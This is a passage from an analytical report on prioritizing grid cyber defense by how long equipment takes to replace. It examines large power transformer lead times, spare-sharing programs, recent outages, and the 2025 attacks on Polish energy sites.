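Peterson, the ICS security specialist who argues for preparing to recover, was disappointed by CCE when a book about it came out in 2021. CCE's promoters had argued for years that a skilled attacker who targets a critical infrastructure company will get in, whatever the company does. If so, he reasoned, extra security controls are pointless and all effort should go into reducing the consequences. Yet after the ranking, CCE moves on to a detailed but fairly traditional security assessment, and the fixes it recommends can be ordinary measures that make an attack less likely to succeed.

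Peterson doesn't accept the premise either. He thinks defenders can make a successful attack unlikely but never impossible, so after some basic security they should often turn to reducing the consequences. His simpler alternative is to identify the worst events a cyber attack could cause, then find a way to make each one less harmful, for example through faster recovery or alternate sources of supply.

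*CCE Phase 1*, published the year before, partly addresses Peterson's criticism. Freeman and colleagues write that the priority in the last phase is to make the physical damage impossible by changing the engineering or process, with detection and other measures for cases where that can't be done. Peterson concedes that a national laboratory has good reason to consider both likelihood and consequence, and that the method is billed only as "consequence-driven." His criticism is mainly about what organizations do after they rank their systems, and the ranking itself still depends on consequences.

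CCE also takes a lot of work. Peterson mentions engagements that occupy a team from the laboratory and the company's own staff for six to twelve months, which he says is feasible for the most critical organizations. That is a long time to spend on a short list of events, particularly compared with EPSS scores, which are free and change daily. A company could use both methods, with CCE every few years to decide which equipment matters most and likelihood scores every day to choose which flaws around it to fix first.

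Public information about results comes mostly from the laboratory. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), an article on the laboratory's website, reports that CCE began in 2016 with $300,000 and has received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018. Researchers have carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defense sites, and 11 companies have licensed the method. The funding comes to a little over $1 million per engagement, although some of it presumably paid for developing the method.

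The article describes the first trial, with a Florida utility, as a success that changed how the company ran its digital systems. In a later project, a large natural gas company wanted to know how an attack could cut gas flow enough to affect power plants. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

The gas project is decent evidence that ranking by consequence can shorten a list, which a team with too few staff needs. It is much weaker evidence that the right items were on the list. Oberhaus reports no measured reduction in damage or recovery time, and one would be hard to measure because the events CCE is meant to prevent are so rare.

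Testing whether the scores are repeatable would be easier. Two teams could rank the same events separately and compare the results. Freeman and colleagues expect members of a team to disagree, and advise them to discuss outlying scores before settling on a combined one. They don't report how large the disagreements usually are.

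## Why a large transformer takes years to replace

A CCE score is less useful when nobody knows the repair time. Large power transformers are among the few kinds of equipment with good public figures for this, because utilities order them often and consultants survey the wait times. The US Department of Energy's 2024 report on these transformers gives quoted lead times of 36 months, and up to 60. Once a suitable unit exists, moving and installing it takes 3 to 4 weeks.

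With a 36-month lead time, those last weeks are about 2.5% of the total. A utility that wants to replace equipment much faster has to avoid the wait for the factory, which is the reason to keep spares.

### From the order to the factory gate

The buyer of a large transformer specifies the voltage on each side, the power rating, the cooling, the electrical behavior during a fault and the space available at the substation. The manufacturer's engineers design a unit to meet these requirements, and the buyer approves the drawings before production starts.

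Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to *Innovation for the transformer supply chain* (Pereira, 2026). For the average to be that low, they must build at least 70% of designs only once (building 70% once and 30% twice gives exactly 1.3), so more than half of all large transformers are the only one of their design. A transformer of another design can sometimes replace a failed one, but engineers have to check that it suits the site.

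The next constraint is materials. A transformer has a core of thin steel sheets with copper wire wound around it. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates that a conventional transformer needs 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of capacity. At that rate, a 300 MVA unit would need roughly 310 tons of steel and 20 tons of copper.

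The core requires grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction and so wastes less energy. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that only one US mill makes this steel. *Making the connection* (2025), a market study by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that US manufacturers also import finished cores from Mexico and Canada to avoid the tariffs on imported steel. Manufacturers told the firm that suitable copper wire and skilled workers were scarce too.

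The order then waits for a production slot. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose 116% for power transformers and 274% for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of the transmission grid. Buyers responded by reserving slots further ahead, which lengthens the queue for anyone whose transformer fails unexpectedly.

Paying more can move a buyer up that queue. Tuddenham quotes Dvorkin as saying that transformers "will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium," and asking whether that will be a small utility or a big data center company. If Dvorkin is right, two owners of the same model could wait quite different lengths of time for a replacement.

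After building the unit, the manufacturer dries its insulation, fills the tank with oil and tests the transformer above its normal voltage, including with surges that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart. Waiting for parts can also delay a nearly finished transformer. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated connections that carry current through the wall of the tank. An owner who needs new bushings to repair a damaged transformer could face the same wait.

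### From the factory gate to energizing

A large transformer weighs 150 to 400 tons, too much for an ordinary truck and for many bridges. Workers usually drain the oil before the trip and ship the bushings and radiators separately. The heaviest units travel by ship, barge or special rail car, then finish the trip on a multi-axle trailer. The haulage company needs permits and a route that can bear the load.

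At the substation, a crew places the tank on a concrete foundation and reattaches the parts. The crew pumps out the air to remove moisture, fills the tank with tens of thousands of liters of oil and lets it settle. Engineers then test the windings, the oil and the protective devices before energizing the transformer and connecting the load.

The Energy Department's figure of 3 to 4 weeks covers this whole stage, although a unit from another continent would presumably take longer. After a cyber attack, the final tests might also take longer than usual, because a new transformer depends on the site's protection and control devices, and the owner would need to trust those again before energizing it. CCE's "confidence" criterion reflects this concern.

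### Averages and extremes

Published lead times for large transformers run from one year to six, partly because some are averages over many orders and others are the longest reported wait. The most useful averages, from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025, are 128 weeks for power transformers, down from 138 a quarter earlier, and 143 weeks (often quoted as 144) for generator step-up units, down from 148. An earlier article by the same firm, Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, gave a figure of about 150 weeks for the two types combined, three times the 2021 level.

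*24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) compares current waits worldwide with waits of 7 to 14 months before the pandemic. Individual companies and analysts report the longest waits. pv magazine (2026) cites the consultancy PwC, and Utility Dive quotes an official at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy. One US factory disclosed its own wait to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president and included the figure in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024).

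| What the figure describes | Lead time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average for US power transformers, mid-2025 | 128 weeks (about 2.5 years) | Wood Mackenzie |
| Average for US generator step-up units, mid-2025 | 143 weeks (about 2.75 years) | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large transformers in most major markets, early 2026 | Well over 2 years | Fayyaz |
| Some specialized units, early 2026 | 3 to 4 years | Fayyaz |
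| Longest waits for high-capacity units, 2026 | 4 years | pv magazine |
| One US factory, 2024 | 5 years | NIAC |
| Transmission-scale units, according to one manufacturer | 3 to 6 years | Utility Dive |

The 128-week average probably understates the wait for an LPT. Wood Mackenzie groups transformers by type, not size, so its "power transformers" presumably include many below 100 MVA, and Schwartz notes that larger units have longer lead times. The Energy Department's figure of 36 months, or 156 weeks, may well be closer for LPTs.

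The mid-2025 survey average seems to be the most recent one, and the law firm Foley was still citing it in 2026. Later reports don't suggest a large change. Tuddenham gave the lead time as more than two years in November 2026, and Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) mentioned orders that can take more than three.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes all this. He says in POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that "there is not a shortage" and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer, at any voltage, within 12 to 14 months. In his view, utilities wait longer because their purchasing rules and approved vendor lists exclude other suppliers.

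Tarver sells transformers, so he has an interest in this answer. He also measures lead time from the buyer's approval of the drawings, whereas Wood Mackenzie measures it from the order, and POWER found his claim hard to check. But he could be partly right, and that would matter for defense priorities. If a utility lost a crucial transformer, it might waive some of its purchasing rules, a manufacturer might move the order forward, or another customer might give up a nearly finished unit. Lead times for ordinary orders would then overstate how long an emergency replacement takes.

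A defender would rank a large transformer above an office server whether replacing the transformer takes 1 year or 5, because staff can rebuild the server in days. This uncertainty matters more when choosing between two transformers. A national average is useless for that choice, and the owner needs a current delivery quote for each unit.

Those quotes will go out of date. Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortage of generator step-up units to shrink from more than 700 in 2025 to about 140 in 2030, as factories expand and cuts in support for renewable energy reduce demand. According to POWER, Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in the United States in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy expects to open the country's largest plant for making them by 2028. Some of the new capacity won't help much with the largest units. Walton (2026), in *Hitachi to double US production of small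 and medium-sized power transformers*, describes another Hitachi factory that will make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA, mostly below or not far above the LPT threshold.

Yao and Dvorkin are less optimistic. They project how much equipment the grid will need through 2030, including replacements for old units, and compare it with the materials likely to be available. According to Tuddenham's account of their study, the country would be almost 15% short of transformers if electricity demand kept growing fast, and about 25% short if a trade disruption also cut material supplies. With modest growth, there would be enough.

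The two forecasts measure different things. Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because factory data are often proprietary. Their model would therefore miss a shortage of workers or test equipment. Wood Mackenzie counts announced factories, which may open late or not at all. A utility that ranks systems by equipment replacement time should redo the ranking every year or so.

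### When losing a transformer interrupts service

Planners generally design high-voltage grids to keep running after the loss of any single large component. Suppose a substation has three transformers that can each carry 100 MW, and its customers use 180 MW. If one fails, the other two can carry 200 MW, so everyone keeps their power. If a second fails, only 100 MW of capacity is left, and operators have to reroute 80 MW or cut customers off.

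The Energy Department's 2024 report estimates that about 17% of the highest-voltage substations it studied were crucial to the wider grid. Removing the transformers at most of the others barely changed how the grid performed.

Ranking by equipment replacement time alone does little to separate the crucial substations from the others, because transformers at the highest voltages are nearly all large, custom-built and slow to replace. A defender who treated all of these substations as top priorities would spend about five-sixths of the effort on sites outside the crucial group. NERC's rule for equipment at 500 kV and above has a similar limitation, since it gives the computer systems there at least a medium rating even if the grid could easily do without the substation.

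The 17% figure doesn't apply to several losses at once. A grid that can keep running after losing any one of five substations may not keep running if it loses all five, and an attacker could try to disable more than one.

At a substation with spare capacity, the danger of a slow replacement is a second failure before the new unit arrives. Suppose one of the three transformers in the example burns out, and each of the other two has an independent 1% chance of failing per year (an invented rate). Replacing the first takes 132 weeks, which is the 128-week average plus 4 weeks for transport and installation. The chance that at least one of the others fails before then is:

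1 − 0.99^(2 × 132 ÷ 52) ≈ 5%

With a suitable spare at hand, replacement would take 4 weeks and the chance of a second failure in that time would be about 0.15%, roughly 30 times lower than without a spare. Comparing the two chances is one way to measure the reduced slack that the simple risk formula leaves out. When failures are rare, the chance of a second one is almost proportional to the replacement time.

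The calculation also needs a failure rate, so someone who prefers recovery time because likelihoods are hard to estimate still has to estimate one, at least where there is spare capacity. The assumption that failures are independent is often wrong, since a fire, a war or an intruder can disable several transformers together.

### Outages in Iberia, London and Ukraine

Three recent power outages, none caused by a cyber attack, show how much the time to restore service can differ from the time to replace equipment.

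On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traced the blackout to a rapid rise in voltage, which made generators disconnect one after another. Operators re-energized Portugal's transmission grid shortly after midnight, about 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's by around 4 a.m.

The blackout affected more than 50 million people, but restoring power didn't have to wait for new large transformers. Protective devices had disconnected equipment before the high voltage could ruin it, which made the blackout worse but the recovery much faster. If those devices had failed to act, the outage might have started more slowly and left broken hardware behind. Like Colonial Pipeline, this blackout would have been near the bottom of a ranking based on equipment replacement time, although it was one of the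 largest in European history.

The fire at London's North Hyde substation a month earlier did ruin equipment. The site had three large transformers, two in use and a third on standby to take over automatically. Late on March 20, 2025, one caught fire. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's National Energy System Operator, explains that the fire damaged the transformer next to it, whose protection systems disconnected it 28 minutes later. The third was undamaged and more than 30 meters away, but the same automatic action disconnected it too. Heat, smoke and the firefighters' needs then kept the site shut.

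The outage cut power to 71,655 customers but had little effect on the wider transmission system. NESO reports that all but two of the main local network company's 66,919 customers had power again by 12:24 the next day, about 12 and a half hours after the site went dark. That was too little time to order, build and install a new transformer.

Losing all three transformers within half an hour would have been almost impossible if they had failed independently. The substation nominally had spare capacity, but two of its transformers dated from 1968 and stood side by side without the fire barrier or distance that current standards call for. Transformers that share a control system could also fail together. Before counting on spare capacity, a defender should ask whether the event that disables one transformer could disable the spare capacity too.

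Acting on likely failures might have prevented the fire, although likelihood was misleading at another point in this case. In July 2018, oil samples showed high moisture in either the bushing that later failed or one beside it on the same transformer. The owner's guidance treated such a reading as a sign of "an imminent fault." The owner recorded the reading but didn't replace the bushing, and in 2022 it put off basic maintenance.

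Heathrow Airport's managers knew that losing any one of its three power supply points would stop critical systems, and that rearranging the network by hand would take 10 to 12 hours. But they thought such a loss unlikely and made the mistake of not setting up the network to switch quickly. When a fault at the North Hyde substation cut off one of the supply points, the airport closed and airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's article *Heathrow blackout traced to long standing unaddressed substation fault*. Three data centers also lost their supply but kept running on backup generators.

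Heathrow is a good example of why a low likelihood isn't enough reason to dismiss a risk with large consequences. It is a weaker argument for ranking by equipment replacement time, because that would have drawn attention to the transformers, while the airport needed a faster way to switch between supplies that were still working. NESO recommends that essential sites with several supply points consider faster switching, which would help after the loss of a supply for any reason, including a cyber attack.

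In Ukraine, equipment losses led to long power interruptions. The International Energy Agency reported in 2024 that in 2022 and 2023 Russian forces occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of the country's generating capacity, and missiles and drones damaged about half of its large substations. After more attacks in 2024, available generation fell more than 2 GW short of the summer peak demand of 12 GW.

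For months afterward, operators rationed power through scheduled outages. A household could get its electricity back within hours and lose it again the next day, so no single service restoration time describes the disruption. A defender who recorded only the length of each outage would have seen figures like those from North Hyde.

Missiles caused this damage, and the cyber attacks on Ukraine's grid have led to far shorter outages, so the wartime losses can't be used to estimate how likely an intruder is to destroy equipment on that scale. The losses also include power plants, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rationing came from missing transformers. But they show that spare capacity can run out when many losses come close together. Ukraine's crews repaired what they could, and partner countries sent used and spare transformers because new ones would have taken too long.

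## What spare-transformer programs change

A suitable spare cuts the time to replace a large transformer from about 132 weeks to about 4, so having one can matter more than any difference between two manufacturers' quotes.

A utility might have to wait 200 weeks for a new unit to replace one transformer and 100 weeks for a new unit to replace another. A ranking by lead time puts the first transformer on top. But if the utility has a spare that fits only the first, replacing that transformer takes about 4 weeks and replacing the second takes about 104, so the order reverses.

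The priority order changes again whenever someone uses a spare. If ten transformers share one spare, each has a replacement time of 4 weeks until the first failure. Replacing any of the other nine would then take years, until the utility restocks. If two fail on the same day, only one gets a quick replacement.

Even the 4-week timeline requires preparation. PJM runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states, and its *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces* gives utilities target dates for restoring equipment. The targets assume that an exact spare is in stock and that the utility can arrange heavy transport within about two weeks. Extra site work or slow permits can make restoration take considerably longer.

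A mandatory US planning standard, NERC's TPL-001, already takes spares into account. Planners must ask whether a utility's spare equipment strategy could leave it without a major item with a lead time of a year or more. If so, they simulate the grid without that item, first with everything else working and then with certain single failures added, as PJM (2026) explained in a request to its transmission owners. Transmission planning is also a focus of compliance monitoring for 2026, according to *TPL-001-5.1 Spare Equipment Strategy*, a notice from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas.

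NERC's security standards have no such test. The planning rule has a single threshold, so it treats a one-year wait for a replacement the same as a five-year wait. It also doesn't specify which computers to defend. But a security team could use the results, which identify equipment that can't be replaced quickly and estimate how well the grid would run without it.

### Spares that utilities own

The simplest arrangement is for a utility to buy its own spare transformers. GAO interviewed officials from ten utilities for *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), and most of the utilities kept spare equipment. Some of it was in storage ("cold"), and some was in operation but redundant ("hot"). Some utilities could also replace a critical transformer with one from a less important substation.

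A cold spare is probably safer from a cyber attack than a hot spare, because it isn't connected to anything. An intruder who controlled a substation's devices might be able to damage a hot spare along with the transformer it backs up.

A few spare transformers can cover most ordinary failures. A utility might have 20 interchangeable transformers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing per year, and need 132 weeks to restock its spares. One spare would have about a 91% chance of covering every failure in that time, and two would have about a 99% chance. But if an attacker disabled four transformers at once, two spares would replace only half of them, and none would be left.

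Many utilities can't afford spare transformers. Officials told GAO that a large transformer can cost as much as $10 million, and one utility paid over $400,000 to truck one about 275 miles. Some utilities said a spare was beyond their budget even though they operated transformers critical to the whole grid. A few larger utilities had persuaded regulators to let them charge customers for some, but not all, of their spares. In 2024 NIAC, the president's infrastructure advisers, suggested that FERC support including more critical spares in the rates it regulates.

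Making transformers interchangeable is also slow. One utility took about 15 years to complete a long-term purchase contract because its staff struggled to agree on specifications. It ended up with fewer types of transformer and so needed fewer types of spare.

### Sharing programs

US utilities have four main programs for sharing spares. The details below come mostly from GAO's 2023 review.

| Program | Who owns the spares | What makes them available | Does it add stock? | Participants |
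| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEP | Participating utilities | A terrorist attack and a presidential emergency declaration | Yes, if a utility has fewer than its required number | 57 owners |
| SpareConnect | Participating utilities | An emergency or unusual failure, if the owner agrees | No | 120 owners |
| RESTORE | Participating utilities | A catastrophe or physical attack that cuts off customers or affects grid stability | No purchase requirement described | 18 companies, with 40 utilities |
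| Grid Assurance | Grid Assurance | An event that the subscriber declares, such as a cyber attack, storm or earthquake | Yes | 31 companies |

The Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) is the strictest spare-transformer program. Federal regulators approved it in 2006, and the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for investor-owned utilities, runs it. Each member must keep a set number of transformers, buying more if necessary, and must sell them to another member after a "triggering event." The IEEE/PES Transformers Committee, a professional body of transformer engineers, describes this as an act of terrorism that disables at least one substation and leads to a presidential emergency declaration.

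A fire like the one at North Hyde therefore wouldn't qualify, however much equipment it destroyed. A deliberate attack might not qualify in time. In December 2022, attacks on two North Carolina substations cut power to about 45,000 customers, and investigators were still working out the motive in early 2023. After a cyber attack, it could take just as long to establish who was responsible and whether it was terrorism.

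SpareConnect, which the Edison Electric Institute also runs, is an online tool that puts equipment owners in touch with one another. It can shorten the search for a spare, but owners don't have to sell, and they negotiate any sale themselves. RESTORE, from the North American Transmission Forum, helps its members find replacement equipment after a disaster. Forum members pay extra to join RESTORE, which the forum intends as a supplement to the other programs.

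Grid Assurance is a company that buys equipment, stores it in its own warehouses and plans the transport in advance. Subscribers pay a fee for access. It is the only one of the four programs whose triggers, as GAO lists them, specifically include cyber attacks.

Grid Assurance sizes its stock for a 98% chance of meeting its subscribers' modeled need. If a subscriber had a 98% chance of getting a spare, its average replacement time would be:

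0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 132 ≈ 6.6 weeks

If the chance that the stock will be large enough were 80%, the average would be about 30 weeks, so a small error in estimating that chance changes the average a lot. The estimate depends on how often disasters and attacks happen and how many transformers each one destroys.

These programs are largely untested. According to the Energy Department's 2024 report, nobody had triggered STEP, and Grid Assurance had not yet supplied a replacement transformer. No public account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a later use of either. This is partly good news, since STEP can be triggered only after a terrorist attack, but it also means that nobody knows how quickly these programs would deliver in an emergency. Defenders should probably plan on 4 weeks for a utility with its own spare and be more cautious when the spare belongs to someone else.

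None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that GAO interviewed took part in an industry program for sharing spare transformers. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others hadn't heard of the programs. They had mutual aid agreements with neighboring utilities, but these mostly covered repair crews. GAO's sample was small, but *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) also says that STEP and Grid Assurance largely leave out cooperatives and public utilities.

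A transformer at a small utility could therefore take years longer to replace than an identical one at a large utility nearby. GAO points out that small utilities may own equipment whose failure would cause a large outage. It would be sensible for a government agency offering free AI tools to consider those utilities first.

### Designs for faster replacement

Engineers have also tried to shorten the 4 weeks and to build spares that fit more than one site. The best-known trial tested RecX, a "recovery transformer" that the US Department of Homeland Security developed with industry. It replaces one large transformer with three single-phase units, each smaller and easier to move. In 2012, crews took the units from St. Louis to Houston and energized them in under six days.

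That result is encouraging, but the crews knew the route and the destination in advance. After a real attack, they would also have to clear away damaged equipment. WattStock, a private company, later worked on a seven-day replacement, but its funding stalled.

Another approach is to make the transformer adjustable. According to the Department of Energy's *R&D Efforts to Address Transformer Supply*, the department and General Electric built and deployed a "flexible" transformer that connects to the grid at 165 kV and can supply 57.5, 69 or 80.5 kV. Engineers can also adjust its impedance, which limits the current during a fault and affects how transformers connected in parallel share a load. A spare with the wrong impedance might overload itself or the transformer it is paired with, even if its voltages match.

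One adjustable unit could therefore replace several different designs. This unit is rated at up to 100 MVA, only just enough to count as an LPT, so it doesn't show that the idea would work for the largest transformers.

These designs have not become standard. In slides from early 2026, Poorvi Patel (2026), of Hitachi Energy, was still asking whether a flexible transformer should be one that works at several voltages or a modular one for emergency and temporary use, and she wrote that the field needed innovative solutions.

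Smaller utilities suggested to GAO that the government keep a reserve of small mobile substations, mounted on truck trailers, that could supply customers while a utility waited for a permanent replacement. But Energy Department officials cautioned that the transformers in mobile substations can differ a lot from large power transformers, so they may be more useful for local service than for the high-voltage grid.

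### Are there enough spares?

In 2016, US utilities reported spares equal to 116% of the transformers at the country's most crucial substations. Yet in 2024, NIAC titled its report *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*.

Both could be right, because they measure different things. The 2016 figure compares spares already in stock with the transformers at certain substations. NIAC describes how hard it is to buy a new transformer, and doesn't count emergency spares. It also covers a much wider range of equipment, including the small transformers near homes, and defines a large power transformer as any that operates above 34.5 kV. Many of those are rated far below 100 MVA.

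The shortage could still reduce the number of spares. A utility that can't get a transformer for a new project might install one from storage and then wait years to replace it. Giamo refers to "dwindling reserves of spare equipment" but gives no figures, and the 2016 count is ten years old, so it's hard to say whether the percentage is higher or lower now.

Even an accurate national total would be a poor guide to whether a particular transformer could be replaced, mainly because a spare for one type may not fit another. Suppose the crucial substations had 500 transformers of one type and 500 of another, with 1,000 spares for the first type and 160 for the second. Spares nationally would equal 116% of the transformers in those substations, but 340 transformers of the second type would have no spare.

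Moving a spare to where it is needed also takes time. The largest transformers travel on special rail cars called Schnabel cars, and GAO reports that only 10 in the United States were dedicated to the electrical industry in April 2023. One utility had two custom rail cars for transformers, both out of service for repairs when the auditors visited. If 30 transformers needed Schnabel cars at once and each round trip took three weeks (an invented figure), the last ten would leave six weeks after the first. That would be a serious delay during a blackout, but it is far shorter than the wait for a factory to build a new transformer, and a smaller problem than a spare that doesn't fit.

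A spare stored at the same substation as the transformer it is meant to replace is quick to install, but a fire, earthquake or physical attack could destroy both. Storing the spare in a distant warehouse avoids this risk, but delivery takes longer. Fences and barriers at substations help, although officials at one utility said bulletproof walls were too expensive to build across their whole system.

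If several utilities lost transformers at the same time, they might also compete for the spares that fit them all, and someone would have to decide who got them. To rank by replacement time, a defender needs to know whether a compatible spare exists, who controls it, and whether the same event could lead other utilities to need it.

### Proposals for bigger reserves

NIAC recommended a "virtual reserve" of transformers, with the federal government as buyer of last resort. If orders slowed and production fell below a set level, the government would buy transformers and store them, then release them when waits grew too long. Manufacturers could then expand with less fear of a slump like the one after 2008.

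The government wouldn't buy anything while factories were busy, so this reserve wouldn't ease today's shortage. Utility Dive reported that it would be an economic tool and not a physical reserve, although NIAC expects the purchases to build up a physical stock over time.

The delay avoids one of the main objections to a federal stockpile. Industry officials told GAO that government purchases would add to demand, raising prices and making other buyers wait longer. They also said a stockpile would need many types of transformer and could duplicate what utilities already do.

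*Electricity Distribution Transformers* (Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, lists a virtual reserve among its policy options for Congress, but only for the smaller transformers used in local distribution. The government would set a quota and, if the market fell short of it, buy the difference. This might help after a storm, but it wouldn't provide a replacement for a large power transformer.

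Giamo proposes to start buying sooner through Project SURGE, in which the government's Export-Import Bank would lend money to an independent corporation to stockpile grid equipment and the materials for making it. Utilities, data centers and manufacturers would choose what to stockpile and pay a fee for access. They could draw on the stock in an emergency, or for routine use if they replenished it.

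Routine use would keep the equipment from becoming obsolete, but it could leave the warehouse short when an attack came, since replacing an LPT takes years. A minimum stock reserved for emergencies would reduce that problem. SURGE would also be buying in a tight market, which is what worried the officials GAO spoke to. Giamo expects the steady demand to encourage US factories to expand, though he accepts that the first purchases may have to be imports.

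The US government seems to favor a transformer reserve but hasn't announced one. The Department of Energy's undated page *Energy Reliability* lists "strategic reserves of critical components (like large power transformers)" among its aims. *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain* (Jereza, 2026) describes the department's newer plan, a program worth up to $375 million for domestic manufacturing, refurbishment and standard designs, but doesn't mention a stockpile.

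The department expects the program to cut lead times by up to 10%. That would save up to about 13 weeks on the 128-week average, a small gain compared with having a spare. Standard designs might help more in the long run by letting each spare fit more sites.

Other countries are taking different approaches. Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada's Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) proposes that Canada pool its purchases with other mid-sized powers, which would give manufacturers more reason to expand but wouldn't create an emergency stock. In March 2026, the board of India's Power Grid Corporation approved about 7 billion rupees for cold spare transformers and reactors, another kind of high-voltage equipment. Russia's energy minister said in December that power companies had built up a larger emergency stock of critical equipment, according to state news agency RIA Novosti's *Цивилев*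 (2026).

In their *Joint Declaration on the Baltic Cooperation in Sharing Contingency Reserve Equipment* (2026), the energy ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked their grid operators first to share their existing reserve equipment across borders, then to study whether to buy more together. *Baltic Energy Ministers agree to establish joint contingency reserves* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, lists transformers, transmission towers and generators as possible items and says the operators could apply for EU money to pay for them.

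The Baltic grid operators plan to sign an agreement in January 2027, according to *Baltic Grids Plan Shared Emergency Equipment* (Teige, 2026). As of early December, the Lithuanian ministry had not given an inventory or budget for the reserve, or said when it would be ready. Teige also mentions a cheaper source of spares: retired transformers that still work. In June, Latvia's operator reported sending three such high-voltage transformers to Ukraine.

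The Baltic energy ministers also want the operators to test the sharing procedures in periodic joint exercises. US programs could use similar exercises to find out how long a transfer takes, without waiting for an attack.

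## How long recovery took after attacks on control systems

Real attacks also provide evidence about recovery times, though few are well documented. In most of them, customers lost service for hours or days, or not at all. The systems' owners then often spent weeks or months replacing control devices, rebuilding computers and working out whether they could trust the systems again.

### Poland, December 2025

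On December 29, 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat nearby homes. CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, investigated the attacks. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later, compares them to arson because their only aim was destruction.

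The larger heat plant serves nearly half a million customers. The attackers tried to erase the data on its computers, but security software detected and blocked the attempt.

Each of the wind and solar farms feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff on site. The attackers damaged the substations' remote terminal units (RTUs), which pass measurements and commands between a site and the local grid company. The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska reports that the attack did not affect the stability of the national grid, and would not have done so even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

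Service restoration time was therefore zero, at least for electricity customers, but the owners had a lot of equipment to fix. Besides the RTUs, the attackers wiped some of the computers that display a substation's status. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect faults and isolate the faulty equipment, and the relays would not restart. They also left some communication devices intact but unreachable, apparently to slow the recovery.

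The repair times are not public. Dragos, an OT security company, helped with the response. Its Phil Tonkin said in SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* that a process now existed for repairing the RTUs, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field. The Record quotes Dragos as saying that the attackers disabled key equipment "beyond repair at the site." Neither statement rules out that a workshop could have repaired some of it. No public account seems to give how many devices owners replaced or when grid companies regained control of the last farm.

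The attack in Poland is probably the best-documented recent attack on grid controllers, but the documentation still doesn't include a replacement time for a controller. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rank systems by equipment replacement time.

The power stayed on because most industrial devices keep operating in their last known state when they lose communications, as SecurityWeek explains. That is enough while grid conditions stay much the same. If they change, a grid company may need a wind farm to cut its output, and without remote control the company has to phone the owner or send somebody. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 developed within seconds, too fast for either. A grid that has lost remote control of its wind farms works normally but is less able to handle a second problem, like a substation that has lost one of its transformers.

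Dragos thinks the attackers were in a hurry and could have caused more disruption with more preparation. The outcome in Poland is therefore weak evidence of how much damage such an attack can do. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes it as the first major coordinated attack on many small, scattered energy sites. Dragos' earlier cases involved single sites or opportunistic break-ins.

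### The smaller heat plant

CERT Polska took more than three months to analyze the attack on the smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, gives a more precise timeline than exists for most attacks on control systems:

| Time on December 29 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 5:30 a.m. | The attackers become active in the plant's network |
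| About 7:00 | The attack hits the control systems, and a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down |
| About 7:30 | Staff begin the recovery |
| About 10:10 | The attackers' last activity in the network |

The plant had a short outage, but no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska does not give the outage's exact length. Its summary, *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), credits the operators' prompt response. The operators also had backups of the controllers' programs, so they reset the affected controllers to factory settings and reloaded the programs instead of waiting for new hardware. One other controller never started again, even after a factory reset, and the date the plant replaced it is not public.

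Resetting the controllers allowed a quick recovery but erased their logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could get them back. Losing the logs made it harder to find out what had happened, but keeping the turbine off to preserve evidence would have been hard to justify in freezing weather.

The staff also didn't know they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the event only for information. They started the recovery more than two and a half hours before the attackers' last activity in the network, so the attackers could perhaps have stopped the turbine again.

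CCE scores confidence in the restored system separately from duration, and this plant shows why. Production resumed quickly, but it took months to fully explain the failure. If the attackers had left anything in the controllers, the plant would have been running with it during those months.

After the Polish attacks, CISA and the US Department of Energy advised operators to plan for control devices that no longer work. They said in a notice, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology, that attackers can permanently damage some of these devices. A company following this advice would presumably keep spare controllers as well as backups, since it needs a working device to load a backup.

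### Viasat, February 2022

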